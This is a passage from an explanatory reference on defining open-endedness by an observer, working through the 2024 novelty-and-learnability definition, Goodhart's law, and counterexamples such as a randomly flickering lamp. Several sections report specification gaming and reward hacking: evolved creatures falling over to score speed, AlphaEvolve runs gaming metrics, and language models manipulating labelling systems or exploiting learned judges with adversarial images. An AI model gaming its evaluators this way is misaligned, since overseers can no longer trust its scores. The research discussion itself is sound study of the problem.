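# Defining open-endedness by an observer, and whether a learned observer can be unexploitable

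## Background: open-ended search, observers and Goodhart's law

Open-endedness is the property of a system that keeps producing new and interesting things without a final goal. The term became common in artificial life, a field whose researchers build lifelike processes in computers. The standard example is biological evolution. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, compare life on Earth to a single run of a single algorithm. The run began with something like one prokaryotic cell, has produced photosynthesis, the flight of birds and human intelligence over several billion years, and shows no sign of ending. A machine-learning run, by contrast, ends once it has returned a solution or failed to return one.

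Human technology is the other usual model. Nobody planned the path from the wheel to the vaccine. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) quotes Kenneth Stanley's line that "Every invention becomes a stepping stone to more inventions". Evolution has stepping stones too, and some of them are new problems as much as new solutions. Trees were one way of surviving and reproducing, and once they existed, giraffes could evolve to feed on them.

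### Search with and without a stated goal

An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate solutions, randomly changes the copies and selects among them, usually to reach a goal. In engineering, the selection follows a fitness function, an automatic score that stands for what the engineer wants. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare this to horse breeding in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. An engineer who wants a walking robot might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, and breed from the controllers that went farthest. Other researchers supply no fitness function. Their digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and whatever copies itself persists, which is closer to how selection works in nature.

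A stated goal makes progress easy to check, but it can also lead a search to discard things that would have been useful later. For example, a search for fast runners would discard a precursor to wings that added nothing to speed. Feathers are a likely example from nature. According to a leading theory that Lehman and colleagues cite, they first evolved in dinosaurs for temperature regulation and only later served for flight. A breeder selecting dinosaurs for flight would have had no reason to keep the first feathered ones.

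Dropping the goal is not enough to make a search open-ended. Novelty search, an algorithm that selects candidates only for being different from earlier ones, can find walking gaits that a direct search for walking misses, but there are only so many interesting ways to walk. Once it has found those, it can go on almost forever producing jittery variations that nobody would want to look at. Stanley and colleagues concluded in 2017 that no program came anywhere near the inventiveness of nature. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, still call building a credibly open-ended artificial system an open problem.

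Hughes, Dennis and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, they argue that the ingredients for open-ended AI are now in place, because foundation models, which are large models trained on huge collections of human text and images, can both produce variations on an existing item and judge which are worth pursuing. The paper also defines open-endedness in terms of what is novel and learnable to an observer. However, *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) holds that the field still lacks a rigorous definition, and proposes another.

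### The loop and the archive

Nearly all the artificial systems in this literature run the same loop. A program generates variants of something, someone or something judges them, and the program keeps some in an archive, which supplies the starting points for the next variants. Each item the loop produces, such as a picture, a robot design, a task or a scientific paper, is called an artifact. In ordinary breeding, each generation replaces the last, but the archive lets a later round return to an artifact that led to nothing when it was new.

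Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to around 2016, used people as the judges in this loop. Each picture was drawn by a small neural network that computed the colour of each point from its position. A visitor started from random pictures or one in the public archive, and the site displayed a set of mutated offspring. The visitor chose favourites for the site to breed from, and after some generations published a result for others to build on. The surviving records cover 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry. Nobody gave the visitors a target. One line of descent runs from a face to an eye, then to a frog and then to a car, and no fitness function could have captured the face as a step towards the car.

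Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site with vision-language models, which take in images and text together, in the place of the visitors. Their version makes the steps easy to follow:

1. The model looks at 100 pictures from the archive, in five equal groups: the top-rated, the best of the new ones, the most often branched, the latest, and a random draw. It picks one to branch from, or starts afresh.
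2. The program shows it a population of 15 pictures, and the model selects one or more as parents. This repeats until the 20th generation.
3. The model publishes one picture to the archive and gives it a title.
4. Once the archive holds at least 100 pictures, a fresh copy of the model rates a sample of them from 1 to 5 after every five new publications.

Ten such agents work on one archive in parallel. They use judgement at every step, including step 4, where the ratings determine which pictures appear in the top-rated group the next time an agent looks for one to branch from.

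Earle and colleagues found the human archive more evocative and more diverse than the models', though they call this impression instinctive. They saw people take larger leaps from one publication to the next. In the lineage they compared with the human one, the models also reached a car, but by way of an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

### Measuring a system and selecting inside it

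In this literature, an observer is whoever or whatever judges the artifacts. It can have either of two roles, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

One job of an observer is to measure the system from outside. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics" for grading how open-ended an artificial world is. Geb, a simulated world by Alastair Channon, passed the test at its highest grade. Stanley and colleagues report that this satisfied few people, because Geb and its rivals visibly fell far short of nature. The test may have misjudged Geb, but it did not change Geb itself. Trained models can also do this job. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of artificial societies of language-model agents, an "AI anthropologist" evaluates the agents' behaviour after the fact and does not choose what they do next.

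The other job is to select. Visitors to Picbreeder did this, since the images that had descendants were mostly the ones they liked. Hughes and colleagues use the term "proxy observer" for a judge that sits inside the system and steers it towards what the real, external observer would find novel and learnable. The proxy stands in for the intended judgement, which is usually that of people the designer wants the search to satisfy.

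Earle and colleagues' experiment includes both jobs. The vision-language models guide the search by selecting. Once the archive is finished, the researchers run separate models over it to measure, for instance, how closely its pictures match a list of 1,824 nouns and noun phrases for common objects. These measurements don't affect the search.

A judge's mistakes affect the search only when the judge is used to select. Suppose that a judge rates grey static far too highly. If the judge only measures, it gives an inflated score to any archive with static in it, but the amount of static doesn't change. If the judge selects, static enters the archive, the program breeds from it, and the offspring that look most like static do best in the next round, so the search moves towards static.

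A measure of open-endedness can easily become a selector without anyone noticing. Hughes and colleagues remark that a formal definition raises the prospect of searching for open-ended systems. Anyone who searched by generating many systems and keeping those that scored well would be using an outside measure to select systems.

### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, describes what happens to a measure under selection. Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern is apt to break down when somebody starts to use it as a means of control. Most people know the law in a later form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording is usually credited to Marilyn Strathern, for a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities that Cambridge University Press later put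 online as *‘Improving ratings’* (2009).

Lehman and colleagues describe a clear example from artificial evolution. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks driving their joints. He wanted them to move across land, so he scored each one on its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but the winning creatures were tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them farther. Sims had to change the test so that creatures lost the potential energy of their initial stance before scoring began.

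Researchers call this specification gaming, where a solution satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its intent. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, it is usually called reward hacking. The name "gaming" suggests a deliberate cheat, but *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap between a score and the quality it stands for as a property of the score, whatever the optimiser intends. In its account, the gap widens with search pressure, which is how hard a search selects for a high score, for example how many candidates it tries before keeping the best one.

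Why should more pressure make things worse? *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished:

- Regressional: the score and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the top scorers owe part of their rank to something else. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, and not quite the best ones.
- Extremal: hard selection pushes the search into a region where the old correlation no longer holds. Among creatures that crawl and walk, ground speed is a decent guide to locomotion. Among towers it is not.
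- Causal: the score and the goal go together without the score producing the goal, so that forcing the score up does nothing for the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, learns what the measure is and works on it.

The damage also comes in degrees. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. If large errors are very rare, selection will find few of them. If the distribution has a long tail, so that a few candidates receive wildly inflated scores, a search through enough candidates will tend to select those few. A measure can therefore look excellent on ordinary cases and still fail under selection.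 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern over time, in which a high score does go with real quality early in training, before the measure fails.

Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users, but they had asked for surprising stories, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often it happens. The problem persists with better tools. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an evolutionary search keeps those that score well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use it for mathematics, lists reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user's run produced a new type of list in which "length" meant something else. A critique agent, which checked experiments for known loopholes before they started, caught many of the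 common ones, but others appeared during the search.

### A trained model as the selector

People select well but slowly. Picbreeder's visitors took about eight years to publish fewer than ten thousand pictures. A language model can judge that many in far less time, and it has been trained on a great deal of writing in which people mention what interests or bores them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to pick which tasks a learning agent should practise. The concern was that an agent might forever rearrange silverware in slightly new configurations, which it can learn but which aren't worth learning. Earlier researchers had tried to exclude such tasks with formulas for novelty or interest. According to Zhang and colleagues, optimising these formulas often led to output that satisfied the formula but didn't achieve the goal.

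A trained model can apply much richer criteria than a formula, but it is less clear that it differs in kind. The search keeps what the model accepts and drops the rest, so the model's verdict now plays the role that ground speed did for Sims, and on that view the search has an objective again. The verdict does not set a fixed target, since a model that can see the archive may accept a picture today and reject a near-copy of it tomorrow, and no single artifact would complete the search. The worry about Goodhart's law remains, however, because the law requires only that artifacts be scored and that a search select for those scores.

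Zhang and colleagues accept this about their own method. They expect any model to show pathologies "once it is a target metric being optimized against", and they propose to keep correcting the model with fresh human judgements. Their experiments did not test this prediction, but there are some early signs in its favour. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection that contains Sims's creatures, note that language models can manipulate labelling systems to look better than they are. Earle and colleagues found that using more distinct agents made their archive more varied by their own metrics, but also spread noisy and "potentially adversarial" images through it. In an adversarial image, a model detects something that people do not see. Earle and colleagues say only that the images may be adversarial, and they were not trying to maximise the model's ratings,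 so this evidence is only suggestive.

An observer is exploitable when a search can raise the observer's score while the intended judgement falls. Whether a trained observer can be unexploitable may depend on whether it changes during the search. A fixed observer keeps its initial flaws, and the search has unlimited time to find them. Designers update a co-adapting observer on what the search produces, which can remove a flaw after the search has found it. But the observer then learns from artifacts that were selected because it scored them highly, and it is not clear that training on them brings its scores closer to human judgements.

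## The 2024 definition: novelty and learnability to an observer

Whether a search can exploit an observer depends on how the observer scores artifacts. Hughes and colleagues specify exactly what an observer does as part of their definition of open-endedness. A system is open-ended for a given observer exactly when that observer finds the sequence of artifacts the system produces both novel and learnable. They present this as a formal version of a remark by the researcher Lisa Soros, that an open-ended system surprises us "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

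### The two conditions

In the paper's informal example, the system is a research lab and the artifacts are its papers. The observer is a research student at a different lab, who reads the papers but has no say in what the first lab publishes next.

After reading the first t papers, the student has some idea of what any later paper will contain. Hughes and colleagues represent this idea as a statistical model, X̂ₜ, which in practice would usually be a learning algorithm. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly the model predicts a later artifact, number T. For example, ℓ(10, 15) is the loss when a student who has read ten papers predicts the fifteenth. Because artifacts can be partly random, the definition uses the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)], which one could estimate by running identical copies of the system and averaging the losses.

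A system is novel to the observer if:

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer's model is frozen at any time t, every later artifact T is followed by some artifact T′ that the frozen model predicts even less well. For example, a student who knew only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still.

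This requirement allows the lab to publish dull papers for years, provided that a more surprising one eventually follows. The loss also doesn't have to grow without limit, since a sequence such as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 keeps rising but never reaches 1.

A system is learnable if:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the artifact stays the same, but how much the observer has seen changes. For any artifact T and any two earlier times t < t′, the model from t′ predicts T better than the model from t. For example, a student who has read twelve papers predicts the fifteenth better than one who has read ten.

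The table uses invented numbers to show how artifacts can become both less predictable and more predictable. Each entry is the expected loss on one artifact for an observer who has seen a given number of earlier ones.

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Novelty means that the loss rises along each row, as the artifacts get further away, and learnability means that it falls along each column, as the observer sees more. If both patterns continue forever, the system is open-ended to this observer.

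An observer who keeps up with the system may never notice the surprise growing. After four artifacts, the loss on the fifth is 1, and if the pattern continues, the loss on each new artifact will also be 1. The definition measures how surprising a distant artifact would be to an observer who had seen only the artifacts produced so far. Hughes and colleagues compare this to "potential surprise", which Shackle introduced in economics in 1949.

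### A mouse, a student and an alien

The definition always includes an observer because the same system can be open-ended to one and not to another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps designing new aircraft. It is open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs novel and can learn from them. It is not open-ended to a mouse, because although the designs may be novel to it, it can't grasp the principles behind them, so seeing more designs doesn't help it predict the next one. Nor is it open-ended to a superintelligent alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace, which can analyse every design but finds none of them new.

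In the table, the values in the mouse's columns do not fall, and those in the alien's rows do not rise. The paper describes the designs as learnable to the alien, but its formal condition is stricter. If the alien already predicts every design perfectly, its loss starts at zero and can't fall, so the designs are not learnable to it either. In both cases, the designs are not open-ended to the alien because they are not novel to it.

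### Interestingness and the loss function

Hughes and colleagues account for interestingness, which appears in neither inequality, through the observer's choice of loss function. For them, the interesting parts of an artifact are the features that the observer decides are useful to learn about. A research student probably ignores a paper's font and pays close attention to a new method that gives better results. A loss function for this student would penalise wrong predictions about the method but not about the font.

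The paper's appendices instead describe interestingness as learnability. The two accounts are compatible if the loss selects the features that count and learnability measures whether the observer can make progress on them. But then learnability can't correct a bad choice of loss. If a student's loss scored only fonts, a lab whose typography kept changing in ways a reader could gradually learn would be open-ended to that student, whatever its science was like.

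A footnote limits how an observer may choose the loss. The loss must treat artifacts and predictions equally, and in particular the observer must fix it in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's artifacts, construct others that it finds novel and learnable, and call the system open-ended because of those. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a student who judges a stack of papers without reading them, inventing a separate line of research instead.

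This rule applies only to the loss, so the model can keep learning. But a loss written in advance can only score features that its writer thought to include. The agents in *TerraLingua*, for example, leave behind texts with structures, conventions and meanings that they invent, and it is hard to say before a run which of these a loss should track. Scoring every character would leave nothing out, but then trivial wording would count as much as a new convention. People also acquire new interests from what they read. A student who starts to care about a topic because of the lab's papers has, strictly speaking, changed loss functions, and the definition does not cover that.

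### How researchers have used the definition

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended AI, and restate both inequalities in their own notation.

*ROTATE* (2025) goes further and argues that a working training method satisfies both conditions. The method trains an agent to cooperate with partners it has never met. Each round generates a new teammate that exposes the agent's weaknesses, then trains the agent with all the teammates so far. The paper treats the agent as the observer, the teammates as the artifacts, and "cooperative regret" as the loss. Cooperative regret is how much worse a teammate does with this agent than with its best possible partner. This is quite far from the original definition, since the agent doesn't predict the next teammate.

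The argument for novelty is that the method builds each new teammate to maximise the agent's regret. But the method aims each teammate at the current agent, whereas the inequality is about an agent frozen at some earlier time. For the agent frozen at round t, the teammate from round t + 1 is the one built to be hardest. If the method really found the teammate with the highest possible regret, no later one could exceed it, and novelty would fail. In practice the method also rewards teammates for being competent, and its optimisation is imperfect, so a later teammate might still be harder. The published regret curves do not settle this, because they pair the newest teammate with the current agent. (On most of the six tasks, the peak of that regret falls over the rounds.)

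The evidence for learnability is also indirect. The agent's scores with a separate set of test teammates rise over training, but the condition is about every future teammate that the system itself generates. This doesn't count against *ROTATE* as a training method, but it does suggest that a claim to meet the 2024 definition needs checking against the quantifiers as well as the general idea of new challenges that an agent can learn from.

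### How long a system stays open-ended

Both conditions quantify over all times, but nobody can watch a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues give each observer a time horizon, τ. A system is finitely open-ended with horizon τ if the conditions hold for t and T below τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold no matter how large τ is.

Hughes and colleagues' example of finite open-endedness is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Someone watching successive versions of the agent would keep seeing new abilities and could make sense of the order in which they appeared. But novelty starts to level off after about one month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. AdA is therefore finitely open-ended with a horizon of about one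 month. They argue that with ten times as much computation, it would almost certainly no longer be open-ended.

The finite version has to be read slightly loosely. Novelty requires a less predictable artifact T′ after every artifact T, but the observer sees nothing after the last artifact before the horizon. Unless T′ may lie beyond the horizon, where this observer can't check it, every system fails the condition at the final step.

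An observer can also reach a limit before the system does. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order of increasing complexity will find them both novel and learnable for a long time. Eventually the reader's memory fills up and they start to forget earlier articles. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder, so a longer history no longer guarantees better predictions, and learnability fails. If the articles cover only a narrow field, such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty fails instead once the reader has understood them all.

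### Compression and probability

According to Hughes and colleagues, human technology remains open-ended to humans because we can compress what we know into a form that our collective memory can hold. An appendix to their paper restates the whole definition in terms of compression. The observer now has a method for encoding an artifact as a string of bits, and the method depends on the artifacts seen so far. The length of the string takes the place of the loss:

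- Novelty: with the encoding method frozen at time t, there is always a later artifact that needs a longer string.
- Learnability: with a longer history, the observer can encode any given future artifact in a shorter string.

Compression is linked to prediction because a good code gives short strings to whatever the observer expects. An artifact takes about three bits to encode if the observer's model gives it a probability of 1/8, and about ten if the probability is 1/1,024. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under appropriate conditions.

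The encoding may also discard detail, as a compressed photograph does. A loss function and an error threshold then determine how much the observer can discard, so the judgment again depends on the observer's view of what matters. To avoid depending on one threshold, Hughes and colleagues suggest using the whole curve of bits needed against error allowed. They imagine a grid of these curves, arranged like the table above, with the curves rising along each row and falling down each column. The definition could require this pattern at every level of error or only on average, and they leave open which is best.

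The same paper offers a more practical form of learnability. As it stands, the condition fails if a single artifact teaches the observer nothing. The alternative requires only that a longer history is unlikely to leave the loss as high or higher:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

P is a probability and δ is a small number that may be constant or may depend on the three times. This version is not always weaker than the original, though Hughes and colleagues call it weaker. Suppose that reading one more paper lowers the student's loss by 3 half the time and raises it by 1 the other half. The expected loss falls by 1, which satisfies the original condition, but the loss rises half the time, which is too often for a small δ. A paper that is certain to teach the student nothing, such as an exact reprint, fails both versions.

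### Is the definition subjective?

Hughes and colleagues argue that calling a system open-ended becomes an objective claim once the observer is fixed. This is their reply to the objection that, if open-endedness depends on an observer, there may be no fact about whether a system has it. With the observer fixed, researchers can prove theorems about the claim or run experiments. When the observers are people, an experiment would measure how well they can predict what the system does next.

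I think that is best read as a reply about measurement. Two researchers who agree on an observer can settle their disagreement with data, but the definition does not specify which observer to use, and in the aircraft example the answer depends on that choice. For AI research, Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the pre-eminent observers, because the aim is to produce things people value. They admit other observers so that the definition can cover biological evolution and systems that exceed human abilities. But "humans" is a broad class, and a design that is learnable to an engineer may be as opaque to most people as it is to the mouse.

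They also ask whether all "reasonable" observers would eventually agree, for instance if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of inference, but they leave the question open. For practical use they suggest asking people directly, asking a language model, or fitting a learning algorithm to the artifacts as they arrive. These methods may give different results. If a language model is the judge, the result is an objective fact about what is novel and learnable to that model, and further evidence is needed to show that the result holds for people.

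### Other definitions

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, had already defined open-endedness relative to an observer, but they required only novelty. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something new to that observer. They thought earlier definitions combined too many properties, such as autonomy and intrinsic motivation, and wanted to isolate the basic one.

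If something new always comes, the number of distinct items grows without limit, so an agent that switches forever among a finite set of behaviours is not open-ended. In practice one can only extrapolate, and Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting how many new goals an agent has discovered over time. They would count the agent as open-ended if the total keeps rising, even logarithmically, but not if it levels off.

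Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that the definition admits trivial cases. A process that sets the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on, always produces goals that are new to a naive observer. The same is true of a process that asks a robot to travel at ever higher speeds, each a little closer to the robot's maximum. One of their remedies is a more demanding observer, who accepts only what is "interestingly new".

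The 2024 definition replaces "new" with "hard to predict for a model that has learned from the past artifacts". Counting is therefore not novel, because an observer that has learned to add one can predict every later number equally well. The novelty condition also excludes endless random noise from a fixed distribution, because the expected loss stops rising once the observer has learned that distribution. Neither definition explains what makes something interesting. Sigaud and colleagues leave that to the observer's standard of newness, and Hughes and colleagues to the observer's loss.

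A system can also satisfy either definition forever without getting better at anything. Sigaud and colleagues call this the main limitation of their definition. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* likewise objects that, under the 2024 definition, an agent can keep generating novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring any information that improves its performance.

It proposes an alternative definition using bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward without knowing in advance how good each action is. The "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn that reward on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

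A slot machine with eight levers fails this test, because it takes at most three bits to specify the best lever. An environment that passes is like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value that is negative on average. The agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. There are always more good switches to find, and the agent can't find them without learning more. This definition ties open-endedness to improvement, but it assumes a reward function, which somebody has to choose, just as somebody has to choose the observer's loss in the 2024 definition.

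## What the definition lets in and keeps out

Hughes and colleagues wanted a definition that includes the systems people would call open-ended and excludes the rest. It gives the intended result in most of the cases they try, but a lamp that flickers at random also satisfies both conditions forever. This matters little when the definition is only used to describe systems, but it would matter a great deal if a search were rewarded for satisfying the conditions.

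### Noise on a television

Some learning agents earn a reward for each wrong prediction, because errors usually mean that the agent has reached somewhere unfamiliar. Such an agent can get stuck watching random static on a television, which it can never learn to predict. A definition of open-endedness based only on surprise would have a similar fault, since it would count the static as open-ended.

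Suppose each pixel of the static takes one of 256 grey levels, all equally likely. An observer who expects a mostly dark screen might start with a loss of 10 bits per pixel, and experience would bring that down towards 8 bits, the lowest loss possible. So the static is learnable, at least until the observer's loss reaches 8 bits. But it isn't novel, because a model frozen at any time predicts the next frame exactly as well as a frame a year later. Hughes and colleagues write that novelty disappears once the observer's model has converged, though on a strict reading the static was never novel. Sheth and colleagues also take the definition to exclude television noise.

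Now suppose someone switches the television at regular intervals to a new channel with an arbitrary distribution. Each new channel may surprise the observer, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so watching for longer doesn't improve predictions of it, and learnability fails. Novelty may also fail, because a model frozen during the first channel predicts the third no worse on average than the second, unless the channels keep getting stranger.

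Hughes and colleagues extend the argument about static to today's foundation models, which typically learn from a fixed dataset. The model has learned the distribution of the data, so that distribution must be learnable, and an observer who can model the same data will eventually find nothing new in the output. They allow for exceptions. People with ordinary memories may take a very long time to run out of surprises, and developers periodically retrain the models on new data. The output also depends on the context a user supplies, which could in principle be used to recombine ideas without end, given some outside measure of whether the results are valid.

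### Three observers of a Go program

Hughes and colleagues' main positive example is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. The artifacts are the successive policies, or ways of choosing moves, that it produces during training. Experts find these policies novel because they win with moves that a professional would hardly ever play. Experts also learn from them, improving their results against AlphaGo by studying its games. But AlphaGo then finds new policies that beat even someone who has studied the earlier ones.

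Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An average player finds the policies of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, novel earlier in training. But at some point the style becomes so unusual that the player can no longer work out how to improve from it, so the policies are no longer learnable for that player. An oracle that knows perfect play, and predicts how each policy will do against it, never finds a policy novel.

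Whether a program can surprise the oracle depends heavily on what the oracle has to predict. Knowing the best move in every position doesn't tell it which mistakes a particular program will make, so successive policies might well surprise it if it had to predict the program's moves and not just its results. A program can also produce novel and learnable policies without having explored the whole game. Adversarial search later found simple ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero.

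### A lamp that counts as open-ended

The next example is this reference's own calculation, based on old mathematics. A lamp is on or off, and at each step it changes state with probability 0.1. The observer knows this rule exactly and sees every state as it occurs. The loss is log loss, which equals log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome to which the observer gave probability p.

How well can the observer predict the lamp k steps ahead? Changing state with probability 0.1 is equivalent to the following: with probability 0.2, someone tosses a fair coin and sets the lamp by the result. (Half of these tosses leave the lamp as it was.) After k steps, the probability that nobody has tossed the coin is 0.8ᵏ. If somebody has, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, whatever it was before. So the probability that it differs from the last state the observer saw is:

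pₖ = (1 − 0.8ᵏ) / 2

The expected loss is the binary entropy of pₖ, which is pₖ log₂(1/pₖ) + (1 − pₖ) log₂(1/(1 − pₖ)).

| Steps ahead | Probability of a different state | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.992 |

The loss depends only on the gap between the last state the observer has seen and the state to be predicted, and it rises towards 1 bit as the gap widens, without ever reaching it. If the observer's model is frozen, later states lie across a wider gap, so the loss rises and the lamp is novel. If the state to be predicted is fixed, a longer history narrows the gap, so the loss falls and the lamp is learnable. Both inequalities hold at all times, so the lamp is infinitely open-ended to an observer who had nothing to learn about it. A longer history supplies only the lamp's latest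 state, which soon becomes nearly useless for prediction.

The lamp is equivalent to a switched television with two channels, each showing a still picture. The original switched television does not meet the definition because its channel changes on a schedule, and nothing seen before a change helps predict what comes after it. If the channel changes at random times, the current channel always has some chance of still being on later, so a more recent observation always improves prediction a little.

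A random walk also satisfies the definition. An example is a counter that goes up or down by 1 at each step, depending on a fair coin toss. The best prediction of any later value is the current one, and the expected squared error after k steps is k, because the variances of the steps add up. The loss ℓ(t, T) is therefore T − t on average, which rises with T and, for a fixed T, falls as t increases. The invented losses in the earlier table, which illustrated the two conditions, are exactly these numbers, so an observer who had only that table could not tell a lab making discoveries from a counter driven by coin tosses.

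Cover's *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?* proves two results that show how general the problem is. For any random process, knowing more of the past never increases the average uncertainty about the present. For a stationary process, whose statistics don't change over time, uncertainty about the future never falls as one looks further ahead. For an observer who knows the statistics of the process and uses log loss, these results are the two conditions with "better" weakened to "no worse".

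The strict versions also hold for many of these processes. *Concavity in time of conditional entropy for stationary Markov sources* (Julian and Cover, 2002) shows that in a stationary process whose next state depends only on the present one, each further step ahead adds no more uncertainty than the step before. So if the uncertainty stops rising, it never rises again. Such a process therefore passes unless its uncertainty reaches the maximum after a finite number of steps, as it does immediately with repeated coin tosses.

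*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) makes nearly the same point. Following Jürgen Schmidhuber, it describes a fixed program that computes each state from the previous one and some fresh noise. An observer inside such a process may find the process's states perpetually novel. The lamp and the counter are both programs of this kind. The paper argues that the result is not open-ended intelligence because the program's complexity is fixed from the outset, but the 2024 inequalities do not test for fixed complexity.

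Other definitions exclude the lamp more easily. Sigaud and colleagues require infinitely many distinct items, and the lamp has only two states, although the counter would still pass. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* counts only information that an agent needs to earn more reward. The probabilistic version of learnability also rejects the lamp. A later prediction is worse whenever the lamp ends up in the opposite state to the one last seen. This happens with probability 0.1 one step ahead and nearly 0.5 many steps ahead, which is far too often for a small constant δ. But this version would probably also reject most real systems, since their losses will often rise slightly by chance.

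### What this does to the other examples

The lamp example weakens some of the reasoning about real systems. POET, an algorithm that trains agents on environments that evolve alongside them, is another of Hughes and colleagues' positive examples. They call it novel because mutation produces new and unpredictable environments, and learnable because each mutation is small, so an environment's ancestry is a good guide to its features. A random walk fits this description equally well. Unlike a random walk, POET produces agents that eventually solve environments that direct optimisation cannot, but Hughes and colleagues don't use that fact when they argue that POET meets the two conditions.

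The argument about fixed datasets also has a gap, because it assumes that a model's outputs are independent samples, like frames of static. A model that writes one endless text, with each passage depending on the last, behaves more like the lamp. Even an observer who knew the model perfectly would find a passage a thousand pages away harder to predict than the next one. Such a text could satisfy both inequalities by repeatedly changing topic, whether or not any of it was valid.

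### Why averaging does not remove the noise

Hughes and colleagues expect the definition to handle randomness through the expectation. In their account, taking the expected loss "collapses" irreducible uncertainty, the unpredictability that remains however much one learns. (The technical term is aleatoric uncertainty, and its counterpart, which comes from ignorance, is epistemic uncertainty.)

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 copies of the lamp for one step. In about 900 copies the lamp stays as it was, and the observer loses 0.152 bits per copy. In the other 100 or so it changes, and the observer loses 3.322 bits per copy. The average is 0.469 bits, as in the table. Averaging removes the luck of any one copy, but the result still includes the loss from being unable to know whether the lamp will change.

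That loss is the same for every frame of static, so it cancels when the novelty condition compares two frames. For the lamp, it grows with distance, and the condition detects only this growth.

A better approach is to subtract the part of the loss that no predictor can avoid. According to Cover, describing an outcome takes about H + D bits on average, where H is the outcome's entropy, the unavoidable part, and D is the number of extra bits needed when the predictor uses the wrong probabilities. The lamp's observer uses the right probabilities at every distance, so D is always zero. If the two inequalities applied to D alone, the lamp would be neither novel nor learnable. The same would be true of the counter, because its whole loss is the unavoidable error T − t.

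Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of the irreducible part, but only as a practical fix, because researchers can never measure an expectation exactly. The lamp example shows that the definition would need the subtraction even if they could measure it exactly.

### Estimating the irreducible part

The method they cite comes from earlier work on curious agents. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict both the agent's next observation and the likely size of the error in that prediction. The agent's reward was the actual squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance, so an error the network had predicted earned little or no reward.

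In one test, the network received pairs of handwritten digits. If the first digit was a 0, the second was the identical image, and if the first was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction network kept giving much larger rewards for the random pairs, but the new one learned to reward both kinds equally. In another test, an agent explored a small world of rooms and could trigger noise that replaced about half of its next observation. The noise made an ordinary curious agent explore much less but hardly affected the new one.

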